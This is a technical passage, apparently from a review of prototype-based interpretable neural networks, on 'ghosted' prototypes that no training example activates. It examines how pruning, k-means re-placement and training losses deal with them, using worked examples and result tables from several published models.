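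That finding alone is weak evidence of ghosting, because any prototype that isn't exactly on a training example has a distance above zero, including the k-means centres in KMEx, which had no ghosting in the main comparison. The distance matters when it is large compared with the usual distance between neighbouring training examples. By that standard, the text may describe one prototype well and another poorly, and the user can't tell which unless the display includes the distance.

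Gautam and colleagues judge this kind of display differently in their two papers. In the ProtoVAE paper, they gave FLINT only partial credit for transparency because it uses the nearest training data to stand in for concepts it can't draw directly. KMEx, from their other paper, does the same, and there they defend the choice because k-means is unlikely to put a prototype far from the data. This defence is reasonable for KMEx, but it doesn't extend to models that place their prototypes in other ways.

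Yet to treat all the models alike in a visual comparison on STL-10, they also displayed ProtoVAE's prototypes as the closest training images. Readers of the figure see real photographs, although the model's ghosting rate on that dataset suggests that nearly two-thirds of ProtoVAE's photographs represent ghosted prototypes.

A decoder is more likely to expose a remote prototype, because it generates an image from the prototype's own position, and that image may be noise, as it was for some of PanVAE's prototypes. But a good decoder can hide the problem. ProtoVAE is designed to produce better pictures from such remote points, so a clear picture isn't evidence that the prototype is near any data.

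A poor picture of a prototype doesn't prove ghosting either. Chen and colleagues report that the decoder in an earlier prototype network failed to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural images. The problem there may have been the decoder rather than the prototypes.

Neither kind of display directly reveals crowding. A crowded prototype lies among real examples, so its nearest image is close by and a decoder should draw it well. The only visible clue may be that the pictures of two prototypes look almost the same.

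Showing two numbers beside each picture would help more than improving the picture: the number of training examples that activate the prototype, and the prototype's distance from the example shown. For a linear layer, the prototype's average contribution to the score should also be included. The "importance" values in KMEx's figures already seem to give the number of training examples, which would be zero for a ghosted prototype.

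### Whether prototypes show that a model stays close to its data

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) make a stronger claim for prototypes in *Overlooked and Underutilized*. They argue that tools for explaining models of tabular data neglect where the data lies, and that prototypes can fill this gap by showing that the decision boundary is "anchored in the manifold", meaning the region where training examples of the class are common. This would confirm that the model is interpolating between known examples rather than extrapolating into empty regions. Their position paper doesn't test the claim experimentally.

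The claim is safest when the prototypes are complete examples from the dataset, which is one of the two kinds they discuss. Such a prototype is at a data point by definition, and so is a ProtoPNet prototype just after projection, though that point could still be an outlier in a sparse region. A prototype that training can move freely is not guaranteed to be at a data point. A remote ghosted prototype is a direct counterexample to the claim, because it appears in the explanation as a typical case of its class even though the class has no examples near it.

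Karolczak and Stefanowski also suggest treating a large distance from every prototype as a warning that a new input is unlike the training data. A ghosted prototype far from the training data can suppress this warning. In the six-prototype example, every training point is within 1.2 of its nearest prototype, so 1.2 is a natural threshold. An input at (8.5, 8.5) is 0.7 from B3, so it triggers no warning, even though the nearest training point is 8.5 away. Without B3, the nearest prototype would be 8.9 away and the input would trigger the warning.

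For this purpose, a remote ghosted prototype is worse than no prototype. A crowded one such as A2 is harmless, because inputs near it are also near real examples. Measuring the distance to the training examples instead avoids the problem.

The distance from each prototype to its nearest training examples is more direct evidence of whether the prototypes represent the training data than the ghosting rate is. The ghosting rate can be zero even when some prototypes are far from most of the data, because a prototype isn't counted as a ghost if even one stray example activates it.

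### Could ghosted prototypes be harmless?

There is a sensible case for leaving ghost prototypes alone. Nobody knows in advance how many prototypes a class needs, which Gautam and colleagues list as a limitation of KMEx and of the models they compare it with. It is safer to start with too many than too few. An unused prototype adds only 512 numbers to their models, a tiny fraction of the encoder's size. ProtoPNet also matched an ordinary network on MNIST with a ghosting rate of 0.610.

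Spare prototypes may also help classify rare inputs. The input at (3.2, 0) is 0.4 from a training point of class A and 1.3 from the nearest one of class B, so class A is the better guess. The nearest-prototype classifier assigns it to class A only because of A2, a prototype that no training example activates.

The first point is a good reason to have spare prototypes during training, but not to show them to users afterwards. Kjærsgaard and colleagues recommend starting with plenty of prototypes and then pruning those that turn out to be out-of-distribution.

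A ghosted prototype does harm mostly by leading people to wrong conclusions. Suppose a network for chest X-rays displays a ghosted prototype of an unusual form of pneumonia. The training image in the display activates some other prototype, and the model may treat the unusual form like any other pneumonia. A doctor who sees the picture could still reasonably conclude that the model has learned to recognise that form. Research results can contain the same mistake. The attribute counts on CelebA include ghosted prototypes, so a model could get credit for an attribute that appears only in a ghosted prototype's picture.

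Extra pictures also take time to study. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that too many prototypes overload a reader's working memory and defeat the purpose of the explanation. They acknowledge, however, that researchers still need to measure how explanation size affects people's performance.

For a linear layer, the defence is stronger when the ghosted prototypes are close to the data. The runner-up in the earlier example supplies 46% of the score, so it is not spare, and hiding it from the user would make the explanation less accurate. If it is a near-duplicate of the winner, showing both pictures harms the explanation by making one concept look like two.

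Whether a ghosted prototype helps classify rare inputs depends on where it is. A2 is close to a training example of its class, but B3 is not. The classifier would assign an input at (8.5, 8.5) to class B only because B3 is labeled B, even though no training example of either class lies within eight units.

Held-out data can test whether a ghosted prototype helps with rare inputs. The test compares the model's accuracy with and without the prototype on the held-out examples that activate it. If accuracy is clearly better with the prototype, there is good reason to keep it, provided the display states that no training example activates it. If hardly any held-out examples activate it, there is no evidence that it helps with rare inputs.

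## Removing ghosted prototypes after training

The simplest remedy for ghosting is to train the network as usual and then delete the prototypes that the data doesn't activate. This is called pruning, and it has four steps:

1. Count the examples that activate each prototype.
2. Delete every prototype with a count of zero, or every prototype whose share of the examples is below a chosen threshold.
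3. Retrain the layers that come after the prototypes if the deletions change their input. Leave the encoder and the remaining prototypes as they are.
4. Count again and compare the new accuracy with the old.

Deleting a ghosted prototype can't cause another to become ghosted, because the remaining prototypes keep all their examples. One pass therefore brings the ghosting rate on the counted data to zero, as long as the encoder and prototypes stay fixed afterwards. In a nearest-prototype classifier, the training predictions don't change. A linear final layer loses the deleted prototype's score, so it may need step 3.

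A usage threshold deletes ghosted prototypes and also those that only a few examples activate. Those examples then get a different prototype as their explanation.

Projection affects whether to count activations on training or validation data. The training example a prototype is projected onto usually activates it, so a rule that deletes only prototypes with zero training activations will keep it even if it was far from the data before projection. Counting on validation examples avoids this problem, but there are fewer of them, so the counts are noisier. If 0.5% of all inputs activate a prototype, an average of 10 out of 2,000 validation examples will activate it, and a rule that deletes prototypes activated by fewer than 0.5% of examples would delete it nearly half the time by chance. Pruning on validation data also requires a separate test set to measure the effect.

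### From 200 prototypes to 14

Hong and colleagues give detailed figures for ProtoryNet, their text classifier. For each sentence in a review, ProtoryNet computes the similarity to the prototype that the sentence activates. It passes these similarities to an LSTM, a network that processes sequences in order, and further layers then classify the review as positive or negative.

They trained it on Amazon reviews with 200 prototypes. Validation sentences never activated 92 of them, a rate of 0.46. Use of the other 108 was very uneven. The most used prototype matched over 40% of the sentences, and the least used matched under 0.01%. The validation set must therefore have more than 10,000 sentences, so a prototype that matched none of them is very probably rare in the training data too, if it occurs there at all.

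Hong and colleagues then tried six thresholds between 0.2% and 10%. For each one they built a new network from the old encoder and the surviving prototypes, froze both, and trained the LSTM and the layers after it. The 0.5% threshold removed 186 prototypes and left 14, and accuracy stayed at 0.918.

Of those 186 prototypes, 94 were not ghosted on the validation data. Each had matched fewer than one sentence in 200, but together they could have matched up to 47% of the sentences. The real total is probably much lower, because the share of sentences matched by each prototype falls quickly after the first few prototypes.

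For each of six datasets, Hong and colleagues report the smallest number of prototypes that kept the accuracy of the full model:

| Reviews | Prototypes left of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 7 | 0.961 |
| IMDB (films) | 8 | 0.914 |
| Amazon (products) | 14 | 0.918 |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 15 | 0.962 |
| Steam (video games) | 17 | 0.924 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 23 | 0.881 |

These accuracies may be slightly too high. A later table in the same paper gives validation accuracies, and five of its six figures for the standard model match those above. If Hong and colleagues used the same reviews to count activations, choose the threshold and measure accuracy, the apparent lack of damage could be partly luck. Each task also has only two classes, so a few prototypes can easily cover it, whereas a bird classifier with class-specific prototypes needs at least 200 for 200 species.

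Whether the model started with 100 or 400 prototypes, accuracy stayed level while most of them were removed, then dropped past what Hong and colleagues call a "tipping point". Roughly the same number of prototypes remained at that point each time. Hong and colleagues recommend starting with plenty of prototypes and pruning afterwards, so that the number doesn't have to be tuned in advance.

ProtoryNet's results on the hotel reviews suggest that it isn't always necessary to start with many prototypes. The model did well when it started with few, provided its encoder was trained too, because training could move the sentence embeddings towards the prototypes. With a frozen encoder, too few prototypes left some sentences far from all of them.

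### PanVAE's rule and its critics

For PanVAE, Kjærsgaard and colleagues propose deleting a prototype if every training image is more similar to some other prototype, which matches the definition of ghosting. They took the idea from hyperspectral image analysis, where researchers describe each pixel as a mixture of pure materials. The researchers start with more materials than they need and discard any that never account for much of a pixel.

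The paper reports one example, a prototype for the digit 9 that PanVAE's volume loss pushed away from the data. Kjærsgaard and colleagues explain that handwritten 9s vary less than other digits, so the class needed fewer prototypes. They give no pruning counts for their other datasets (Fashion-MNIST, QuickDraw, CelebA and UTK Face) and don't compare accuracy before and after pruning. One deleted prototype is too little evidence to judge how well the rule works.

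Blanchard and colleagues object that PanVAE's published code doesn't prune prototypes by default and that the PanVAE paper doesn't explain when to prune them. Anyone who runs the code unchanged will therefore keep the ghosted prototypes. Blanchard and colleagues also call pruning a "workaround" for side effects of the volume loss.

Leaving noise prototypes in a trained model can distort comparisons with other models. One diversity score measures how much the decoded images of a class's prototypes vary. On the SVHN house-number dataset, PanVAE scored 0.0265 with its noise prototypes and 0.0022 without them, while ProtoGMVAE scored 0.0057. PanVAE therefore looked more than four times as diverse as ProtoGMVAE before the noise prototypes were removed, and less than half as diverse afterwards.

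Blanchard and colleagues have a competing model to promote, but they made the correction in their main table. They also ran PanVAE with a pruning condition from its code, and their conclusions stayed the same.

The complaint that pruning is a workaround is weaker, because pruning after training is a reasonable way to choose the number of prototypes, provided people do it. A more practical problem is that PanVAE places some prototypes at the edges of clusters, where they represent very few images. The pruning rule keeps such a prototype if it is the best match for even one training image, so only a usage threshold would remove it.

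### Pruning by other criteria

Many prototype networks have a pruning step, but it may not remove ghosted prototypes. ProtoPNet finds the training patches nearest to each prototype and deletes the prototype if those patches come from a mixture of classes. This is meant to remove prototypes that represent background, such as sky or leaves, which appears in photographs of many species.

The step also deletes prototypes worth keeping. In *ProtoPShare*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) examined the prototypes that the step removed and judged about 30% of them to be meaningful parts of birds or cars. Two species can both have a bright belly, so a good belly prototype may have neighbours from both. The 30% figure depends on their interpretation of the pictures, and they were arguing for their own method, but the examples they print show recognisable parts.

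Their alternative is to merge similar prototypes. They measure the similarity of two prototypes p and q by how closely their scores agree over the training images x:

similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σₓ (score of p on x − score of q on x)²

Merging deletes one prototype from each of the most similar pairs and adds its final-layer weights to those of the other. In a linear layer, this suits ghosted near-duplicates better than deletion alone. In the earlier example with three prototypes, deleting the ghosted runner-up cut the correct class's total to 0.703, below the best rival's 1.0. Merging the runner-up into the winner instead doubles the weight on the winner's score of 0.693. With the remote prototype's 0.010, the total is 2 × 0.693 + 0.010 = 1.396, so the correct class still wins.

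ProtoPShare also provides evidence for starting with more prototypes than the final model will keep. With a ResNet34 encoder, a bird classifier that started with 2,000 prototypes and merged them down to 400 reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a ProtoPNet trained with 400 from the start.

In *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) use a different criterion for their model, ProtoFlow. The model represents each class as a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. Each distribution is a prototype and has a learned weight. The researchers delete the prototypes with low weights, setting the cut-off with Otsu's method, which divides a set of numbers into a low group and a high group.

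| Dataset | Prototypes removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.0% | 99.39% | 96.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 91.54% | 91.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.9% | 69.80% | 69.63% |

The smallest cut did the most damage, raising the error rate on MNIST about sixfold, from 0.61% to 3.74%. One possible reason is that prototypes with low mixture weights may still win many images. In the formulas as Carmichael and colleagues print them, the raw weights of a class form a vector of length 1, and a softmax then turns them into positive shares. Two entries of such a vector can differ by at most √2, so the largest share in a class is at most e^√2, or about 4.1, times the smallest. Differences in distance can easily outweigh that ratio. Otsu's method adds to the risk of removing useful prototypes because it splits the weights into two groups even when they form only one.

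Carmichael and colleagues already identify the most likely prototype for each image to calculate a diversity score. They could instead have pruned prototypes by how many images each was most likely for.

Other models prune by the weights in later layers. *SIDE* (2025) keeps a fixed number of the largest final-layer weights, sets the rest to zero and then fine-tunes the model. A ghosted prototype stays in the model if one of its weights is large enough. The model in *Adaptive Prototype-based Interpretable Grading of Prostate Cancer* (2026) learns a relevance weight for each prototype on each patch of a tissue image, so a prototype's weight can be high on one patch and low on another. To shorten the list shown to a doctor, someone would still have to delete the prototypes whose weights are low on every patch.

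The criteria differ in how they treat ghosted prototypes and prototypes in regular use:

| Criterion | Ghosted near-duplicate | Prototype that wins many examples |
|---|---|---|
| No activations (PanVAE) | Deleted | Kept |
| Usage below a threshold (ProtoryNet) | Deleted | Kept |
| Mixed-class neighbours (ProtoPNet) | Kept if its neighbours share its class | Deleted if its neighbours are mixed |
| Low mixture weight (ProtoFlow) | Kept if its weight is high | Deleted if its weight is low |
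| Small final-layer weights (*SIDE*) | Kept if one weight is large | Deleted if all its weights are small |

A network that has already been through one of the last three therefore still needs a count.

### Retraining the final layer

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, measured how much retraining the final linear layer helps after prototypes are removed. They added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, so that a ProtoPNet learned to recognise squares instead of birds. Thirty-one volunteers then picked out the prototypes that showed squares, an average of about 81 each. Setting those prototypes' weights to zero lowered validation accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. Retraining the final layer as well reduced the drop to 0.6 points.

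These prototypes were in use, so the figures probably overstate the harm from deleting remote ghosted prototypes. The figures are more relevant to ghosted near-duplicates, which can contribute a lot to the total.

The retraining should exclude the deleted prototypes completely. One method that Donnelly and colleagues tested only penalized the final layer for using them, and some of the deleted prototypes' weights grew back. The encoder and the remaining prototypes should stay frozen. When Rymarczyk and colleagues merged the prototypes in their ResNet34 model down to 400, retraining only the final layer gave the 74.7% accuracy above. Accuracy was 65.9% when they also retrained the prototypes and 63.6% when they retrained everything. Retraining the encoder or prototypes could also create new ghosted prototypes.

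Donnelly and colleagues' own method, Proto-RSet, predicts whether a linear layer can do without a prototype. It fixes the encoder and prototypes and approximates the training loss near the best final-layer weights w* by a quadratic function. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w*, it follows that removing prototype j and readjusting all the other weights raises the loss by about

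wⱼ*² / (2 (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)

The removal is acceptable if this increase stays within a limit the user sets. The increase is small for a prototype with little weight, because the numerator is small. It can also be small for a ghosted near-duplicate with a large weight, because the layer can shift weight from one copy to the other with almost no effect on the loss, which makes the denominator large.

Donnelly and colleagues tried Proto-RSet on a skin cancer classifier with 21 prototypes, ten of which either duplicated another prototype or didn't focus on the lesion. The method let them remove nine of the ten, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The tenth looked as dispensable as the others, but Proto-RSet did not permit its removal, and accuracy fell to 57.9% when they removed it anyway.

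Retraining can also change the explanations that remain. In one bird model, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another prototype that looked quite different. Anyone who has reviewed the model's explanations should review them again after pruning.

### What pruning can lose

Checking overall accuracy is necessary, and it is worth doing after every round of deletions. Accuracy dropped sharply at some point in every model that Rymarczyk and colleagues pruned, and it fell less when they merged 5% of the prototypes at a time than when they merged 10% or 15%.

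But overall accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy on a small group of examples. Hong and colleagues compared the accuracy of a version of ProtoryNet with a frozen encoder on short and long reviews before pruning. Short reviews made up 6% of the Amazon data, and the model's accuracy on them was 0.843, against 0.893 on long ones. If pruning lowered accuracy on short reviews by another 10 points, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points. They don't report the same comparison after pruning.

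Kjærsgaard and colleagues' results on UTK Face show how much a single accuracy figure can conceal. The two models learned to tell men from women:

| | ProtoVAE | PanVAE |
|---|---|---|
| All faces | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| White men (23% of the data) | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Black women (9% of the data) | 91.7% | 94.9% |

The overall figures are almost equal, but the gap between the two groups is 4.7 points for ProtoVAE and 0.3 for PanVAE. Breaking down the results in the same way before and after pruning would show whether the deletions had harmed one group more than another.

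Kjærsgaard and colleagues checked whether the prototypes cover different groups by finding the test image nearest to each prototype, noting the person's race, and calculating the entropy of these labels. The entropy was 1.26 for ProtoVAE and 1.43 for PanVAE, where a higher value means a more even mix. Ghosted prototypes count as much as any others in this calculation, so the entropy before pruning may be too high. Even after pruning, a single nearest image is weak evidence that a prototype represents that person's racial group.

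A more direct check is to calculate the share of each group's examples that have lost their activated prototype. Suppose 0.4% of the images show a rare form of a disease, and all of them activate one prototype that no other image activates. A 0.5% threshold deletes that prototype. The share of images that have lost their prototype is then only 0.4% overall but 100% for the rare form. The model may still classify these images correctly, since another prototype of the same class may match them, but the explanation no longer distinguishes the rare form from the common one.

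Explanations can become less apt even without such a group. In the Yelp model with 15 prototypes, the sentence "it's pricey but well worth it" activates a prototype in which a customer complains about paying so much for poor service. Hong and colleagues don't report which prototype the sentence activated before pruning, so the mismatch may have existed before pruning. The model classified the whole review correctly, so an accuracy check would not reveal the mismatch.

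The distance from each example to its activated prototype can reveal this kind of loss. Deleting only ghosted prototypes leaves these distances unchanged on the data used to count activations. Deleting rarely used prototypes can only increase them, and the examples with the largest increases are worth checking first. If those examples share something that the remaining prototypes don't represent, the deleted prototype should be restored, even if few examples activated it.

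## Placing prototypes where the data is

Pruning does not move the remaining prototypes. If many training images are far from all of them, the model needs prototypes in new places. One can either reposition the prototypes without changing the encoder, or retrain the network with a loss that keeps prototypes close to the data.

### k-means on a finished encoder

KMEx takes the first approach. It freezes a trained encoder, runs k-means on the embeddings of each class, and uses the centres as the prototypes of a nearest-prototype classifier. k-means starts with a chosen number of provisional centres, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

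Running k-means on the six training points from the earlier worked example, with two prototypes per class, puts class A's centres at (0.5, 0.6) and (3.6, 0) and class B's at (4, 1) and (5.75, 0.25). Each centre is the closest to at least one point, and all six points get the right class. With one prototype per class, the centres are at (1.53, 0.4) and (5.17, 0.5), and the point (3.6, 0) is misclassified as class B.

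Once k-means has converged, the members of each cluster are closer to its centre than to any other centre of their class, so a centre whose cluster has any members can't be ghosted on a within-class count. For very large datasets, Gautam and colleagues suggest running k-means on a subset. The guarantee still holds, because the members of each cluster are training images. It fails if the encoder changes after clustering, or if k-means stops early, since the centres may have moved after the last assignment.

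The guarantee doesn't hold when each image is matched to the nearest prototype of any class. Suppose class A has two images at −2 and 2 on a line and many more around 20. With two clusters, k-means puts one centre at 0 and the other near 20. If class B has centres at −2.5 and 2.5, the images at −2 and 2 are each 2 units from the centre at 0 but only 0.5 from a class B centre. The centre at 0 is then ghosted unless some other image is closest to it.

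The classifier also gets both of those images wrong. This is expected, because a centre with members can be ghosted on the all-class count only if the classifier misclassifies all of them.

That helps explain why KMEx became less transparent on STL-10 as Gautam and colleagues added prototypes. When Boubekki and Clemmensen ran KMEx on the same dataset with five prototypes per class, its training accuracy was 94.9%, so it misclassified about 255 of the 5,000 training images. The average cluster had 100 images, and all 100 were unlikely to be misclassified. With 50 prototypes per class, the average cluster would have ten images, and a small cluster of dogs that look like cats could easily contain only misclassified images. On MNIST, training accuracy rounded to 100%, which leaves hardly any misclassified images to form such a cluster.

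The redundancy that Gautam and colleagues blame can ghost a centre only indirectly, by making the clusters small enough for another class to take one over completely.

### Costs and gains of the conversion

Changing the classifier reduces accuracy very little. Across the seven datasets, KMEx was within 0.3 percentage points of the ResNet34 whose encoder it used. The largest gap was on CIFAR-10 (85.3% against 85.6%), and KMEx was 0.1 points ahead on STL-10 and QuickDraw. On STL-10, ProtoVAE was 6.2 points behind the ResNet34 and FLINT was 4.3 points behind. KMEx's result depends on the encoder already separating the classes well enough for the nearest centre to usually indicate the right class.

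KMEx is also quick to train. Training the network and converting it took about six minutes on MNIST, compared with an hour for ProtoPNet and 84 minutes for ProtoVAE. On CelebA it took 66 minutes, compared with nearly six hours for ProtoPNet and more than twelve for ProtoVAE. FLINT was almost as fast as KMEx on both datasets. If the network is already trained, KMEx needs only one pass through the data, followed by clustering.

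The conversion does not make the explanations more robust. Gautam and colleagues replaced pixels with noise, starting with those the explanation marked as least relevant, and tracked the probability of the predicted class. The score is higher when that probability stays high for longer. On MNIST, KMEx scored 0.401 and the ResNet34 0.397, while ProtoPNet scored 0.572. On CelebA, KMEx scored 0.616, below both the ResNet34 (0.671) and ProtoVAE (0.832). The conversion leaves the encoder unchanged, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. A tiny change to a photograph can still change which prototype the photograph activates if it moves the embedding a long way.

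KMEx's heat maps are much closer to the original network's than those of the other models. On MNIST, the divergence was 0.130 for KMEx and at least 0.656 for the other three. This is useful for explaining an existing network, but the comparison favours KMEx because it is the only one of the four that shares the ResNet34's trained weights.

Someone still has to choose the number of prototypes by hand. Accuracy is a poor guide because it hardly changed with the number of prototypes per class. A better method is to add prototypes gradually, count the ghosted ones each time, and stop when the distance from training images to their nearest prototype no longer falls much.

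The choice of clustering method may matter too. Gautam and colleagues tried bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits the data in two, and accuracy fell to 75.1% on MNIST and 26.4% on QuickDraw. They argue that its centres tend to miss the places where data accumulates. That doesn't seem enough to explain so large a drop, since ordinary k-means works about as well with one centre per class as with five. The experiment may contain an error, so the result needs repeating.

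Accuracy drops more when prototypes represent parts of images instead of whole images. In a preliminary test on bird photographs, KMEx reached 78.4% with whole images and 70.0% when it chose the species by a vote across patches. Some of the patch prototypes represented background. Boubekki and Clemmensen's patch version reached 75.2% on a later edition of the bird dataset, compared with 79.1% for the ordinary network. When they added features from earlier layers to get more detailed explanation maps, accuracy fell to 52.8%.

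### New prototypes for other models' encoders

k-means can also re-place the prototypes of a network that has a ghosting problem. Gautam and colleagues ran it on the embeddings of FLINT, ProtoPNet and ProtoVAE and compared the diversity scores before and after. A lower score means that the prototypes overlap less.

| Encoder | Change in diversity score | Datasets that improved |
|---|---|---|
| FLINT | −0.605 to −0.427 | 7 of 7 |
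| ProtoPNet | −0.092 to +0.163 | 1 of 7 (STL-10) |
| ProtoVAE | 0.000 to +0.005 | None |

ProtoPNet's score on MNIST rose from 0.172 to 0.335, which should mean less diversity, but Gautam and colleagues report that the new prototypes looked far more varied than the old ones. Part of the change may come from KMEx's different similarity measure rather than the new positions.

The CelebA attribute counts avoid this problem because they use the labels of each prototype's nearest training photograph. ProtoPNet's count stopped at 32 of the 40 attributes, while FLINT covered the fewest and became unstable with many prototypes. With k-means prototypes, all four encoders kept covering more attributes as the number of prototypes grew.

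One of those four encoders was ProtoPNet's own. Since the embeddings were the same, the limit of 32 must come from where ProtoPNet puts its prototypes, not from what its encoder can represent. FLINT gained the most from the change, which suggests that its encoder also captures more than its prototypes show.

The count is less impressive as evidence for k-means in particular. If one photograph is enough to cover an attribute, any set of different photographs will cover more attributes as it grows. For an attribute that 10% of faces have, 20 random photographs would include at least one example 88% of the time. ProtoPNet's plateau may simply mean that its extra prototypes repeated the same few faces or very similar ones.

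A second test compared the correlations between attributes in the displayed photographs with those in the whole training set. ProtoPNet's correlations differed most from the training set's, and those of the k-means versions came closer as they gained prototypes. Randomly chosen photographs would also come closer as their number grew, so a random baseline would be useful in both tests.

### Why an ordinary network's weights make poor prototypes

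Boubekki and Clemmensen looked for prototypes in a network that nobody had designed to have any. A typical image classifier averages its patch embeddings h₁ to h_R into one vector z, and the score of class j is the dot product of z with a list of learned weights, cⱼ. The dot product of an average is the average of the dot products, so

z · cⱼ = (1/R) Σᵣ (hᵣ · cⱼ)

The score is therefore the average similarity between the patches and cⱼ, which can be read as the single prototype of class j. On this reading, an ordinary network is already self-explainable.

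To test whether these prototypes represent the data, Boubekki and Clemmensen measured the cosine similarity between each prototype and the embeddings of its own class and other classes. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The similarity ranges cover MNIST, STL-10 and the bird photographs.

| Prototypes | Cosine with own class | Cosine with other classes |
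|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 0.46 to 0.51 | −0.05 to 0.00 |
| k-means, one per class | 0.79 to 0.93 | 0.32 to 0.47 |
| k-means, five per class | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 |

A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so the weights point well away from the images they are supposed to represent. For a single k-means centre per class, the angle is about 22 to 38 degrees.

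The weights are poorly aligned because training only requires them to separate the classes. Suppose the images of one class are near (3, 1) and those of another are near (3, −1). Weights of (0, 1) and (0, −1) classify them perfectly, since the classes differ only in the second coordinate. But the cosine between (3, 1) and (0, 1) is only 0.32, because the weights are zero in the first coordinate, which the classes share. The k-means centres would be at (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the images are.

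These cosines do not measure how many prototypes are ghosted. In the example, each weight vector has the highest dot product for every image of its class, so neither is ghosted. If we ignore any constants in the final layer, a class's weight vector in a real network is ghosted only if the network never predicts that class for a training image. On STL-10, which has ten equally common classes, never predicting one of them would limit training accuracy to 90%. The network reached 95.6%, so its ghosting rate must be zero, even though its cosine was 0.46.

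A high cosine does not rule out ghosting either. On MNIST, ProtoPNet's prototypes had a cosine of 1.00 with both their own class and the other classes, because all the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. In the comparison by Gautam and colleagues, more than half of ProtoPNet's prototypes on MNIST were ghosted.

Boubekki and Clemmensen also tried giving the ordinary classifier several weight vectors per class. In preliminary experiments without an extra constraint, one direction came to dominate each class. This looks much like ghosting and suggests that extra prototypes don't spread over the data unless the method makes them.

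### Training with a mixture of clusters

In a variational autoencoder, training pushes the embeddings to follow a distribution called the prior. The prior is usually a single Gaussian, but ProtoGMVAE uses a mixture of K clusters, whose centres serve as the prototypes.

For each image, the encoder estimates the probability qₖ that the image belongs to cluster k. In simplified notation, the loss that Blanchard and colleagues use for the image is

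L = Σₖ qₖ · [Dₖ + Rₖ + log(K qₖ)]

Dₖ measures how far the image's distribution in the embedding space is from cluster k, and Rₖ is the error when the decoder rebuilds the image from that cluster. The last term favours equal probabilities. Summed over all clusters, it is zero when the probabilities are equal and log K (about 3.0 for 20 clusters) when one cluster has probability 1. A separate loss trains a linear layer to predict the class from the probabilities. That layer joins training only after a warm-up phase, so the clusters can fit the data before the classification loss starts to move them.

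The loss encourages clusters to share the images, but it doesn't guarantee that each cluster is the best match for some image. For fixed Dₖ and Rₖ, the loss is lowest when qₖ is proportional to exp(−(Dₖ + Rₖ)). A cluster whose Dₖ + Rₖ is 10 higher than the best cluster's then gets less than 0.005% as much weight, so the image barely moves it during training. The loss multiplies qₖ by Dₖ, so it shares the weakness that Blanchard and colleagues criticise in ProtoVAE, although ProtoGMVAE did spread its images more evenly in their test.

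They also measured the average difference in pixels between an image and the picture of its prototype. ProtoGMVAE had a smaller difference than ProtoVAE on all four datasets, by 13% on SVHN and 70% on Fashion-MNIST. The price was some accuracy:

| Dataset | ProtoVAE | PanVAE | ProtoGMVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| SVHN | 92.2% | 91.8% | 90.0% |
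| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.0% |

The table doesn't report the spread between runs, so the gaps of 0.3 points on the first two datasets may be noise. The gaps of 2.2 and 2.6 points to ProtoVAE on the others are less likely to be noise. Blanchard and colleagues explain that their model keeps images that look alike close together, even when they belong to different classes, which makes similar classes harder to separate.

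The number of clusters is still a manual choice, but accuracy isn't sensitive to it. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy stayed between 91.3% and 91.6% with anything from 20 to 150 clusters. More clusters gave better reconstructions but slower training.

### Training every patch to choose a prototype

ProtoFM, proposed by Turbé and colleagues, works with image patches. Its encoder is a frozen visual foundation model, a large network already trained on a vast collection of images. Training adjusts only about a million parameters on top of it, including those of 300 prototypes. Turbé and colleagues train the model to assign every patch decisively to one prototype, rather than projecting the prototypes onto patches.

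The model sees two altered versions of each image. For each patch, it computes two lists of weights over the prototypes, aₙ from one version and bₙ from the other, each adding up to 1. The assignment loss for the patch is

−log Σₙ aₙ bₙ

If both lists weight all 300 prototypes equally, the loss is log 300, or 5.7. If both put 0.9 on the same prototype, the loss is about 0.2, and it reaches zero only when both put all their weight on the same one. At one point the paper credits a different term, the alignment loss, with producing confident choices, but the formulas show that the assignment loss directly rewards them.

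This constraint requires every patch to have a prototype, but it doesn't prevent ghosting, because some prototypes can still be left without a patch. If all the patches were assigned to the same prototype, the assignment loss would be zero and the ghosting rate would be 299/300. Turbé and colleagues encountered this kind of collapse with an earlier version of the alignment loss. The version they adopted compares the frozen encoder's features for two patches with the prototypes assigned to those patches, and discourages dissimilar patches from sharing a prototype.

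Of the 300 prototypes, only 74 kept any weight in the final layer for birds and 76 for cars. The others aren't necessarily ghosted, since a prototype with no influence on the class may still be the top choice for patches of sky. But some may well be, and a further loss term could keep them that way. It makes the prototypes more distinct from one another, but it skips any prototype that isn't the top choice for at least one patch. Because the code already checks for this, it contains most of what is needed to count ghosts by patch.

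ProtoFM reached 86.3% accuracy on birds and 92.4% on cars, while a plain linear classifier on the same foundation model reached 89.6% and 88.2%. On a set of synthetic birds, removing the assignment loss raised accuracy only from 95.8% to 96.2%, but lowered a score for how consistently each prototype matched the same body part from 0.65 to 0.41. The assignment loss therefore makes prototypes more consistent while reducing accuracy only slightly, though neither accuracy nor the consistency score measures ghosting.

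### Pulling every prototype towards an example

Other models train each prototype to be close to at least one training example. *ProtoX-AD* starts its prototypes at k-means centres and adds a coverage loss, which is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training example of its class. According to the paper, this loss is meant to prevent ghosting. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) uses a similar term in a text model, rewarding each prototype for being similar to at least one training sentence.

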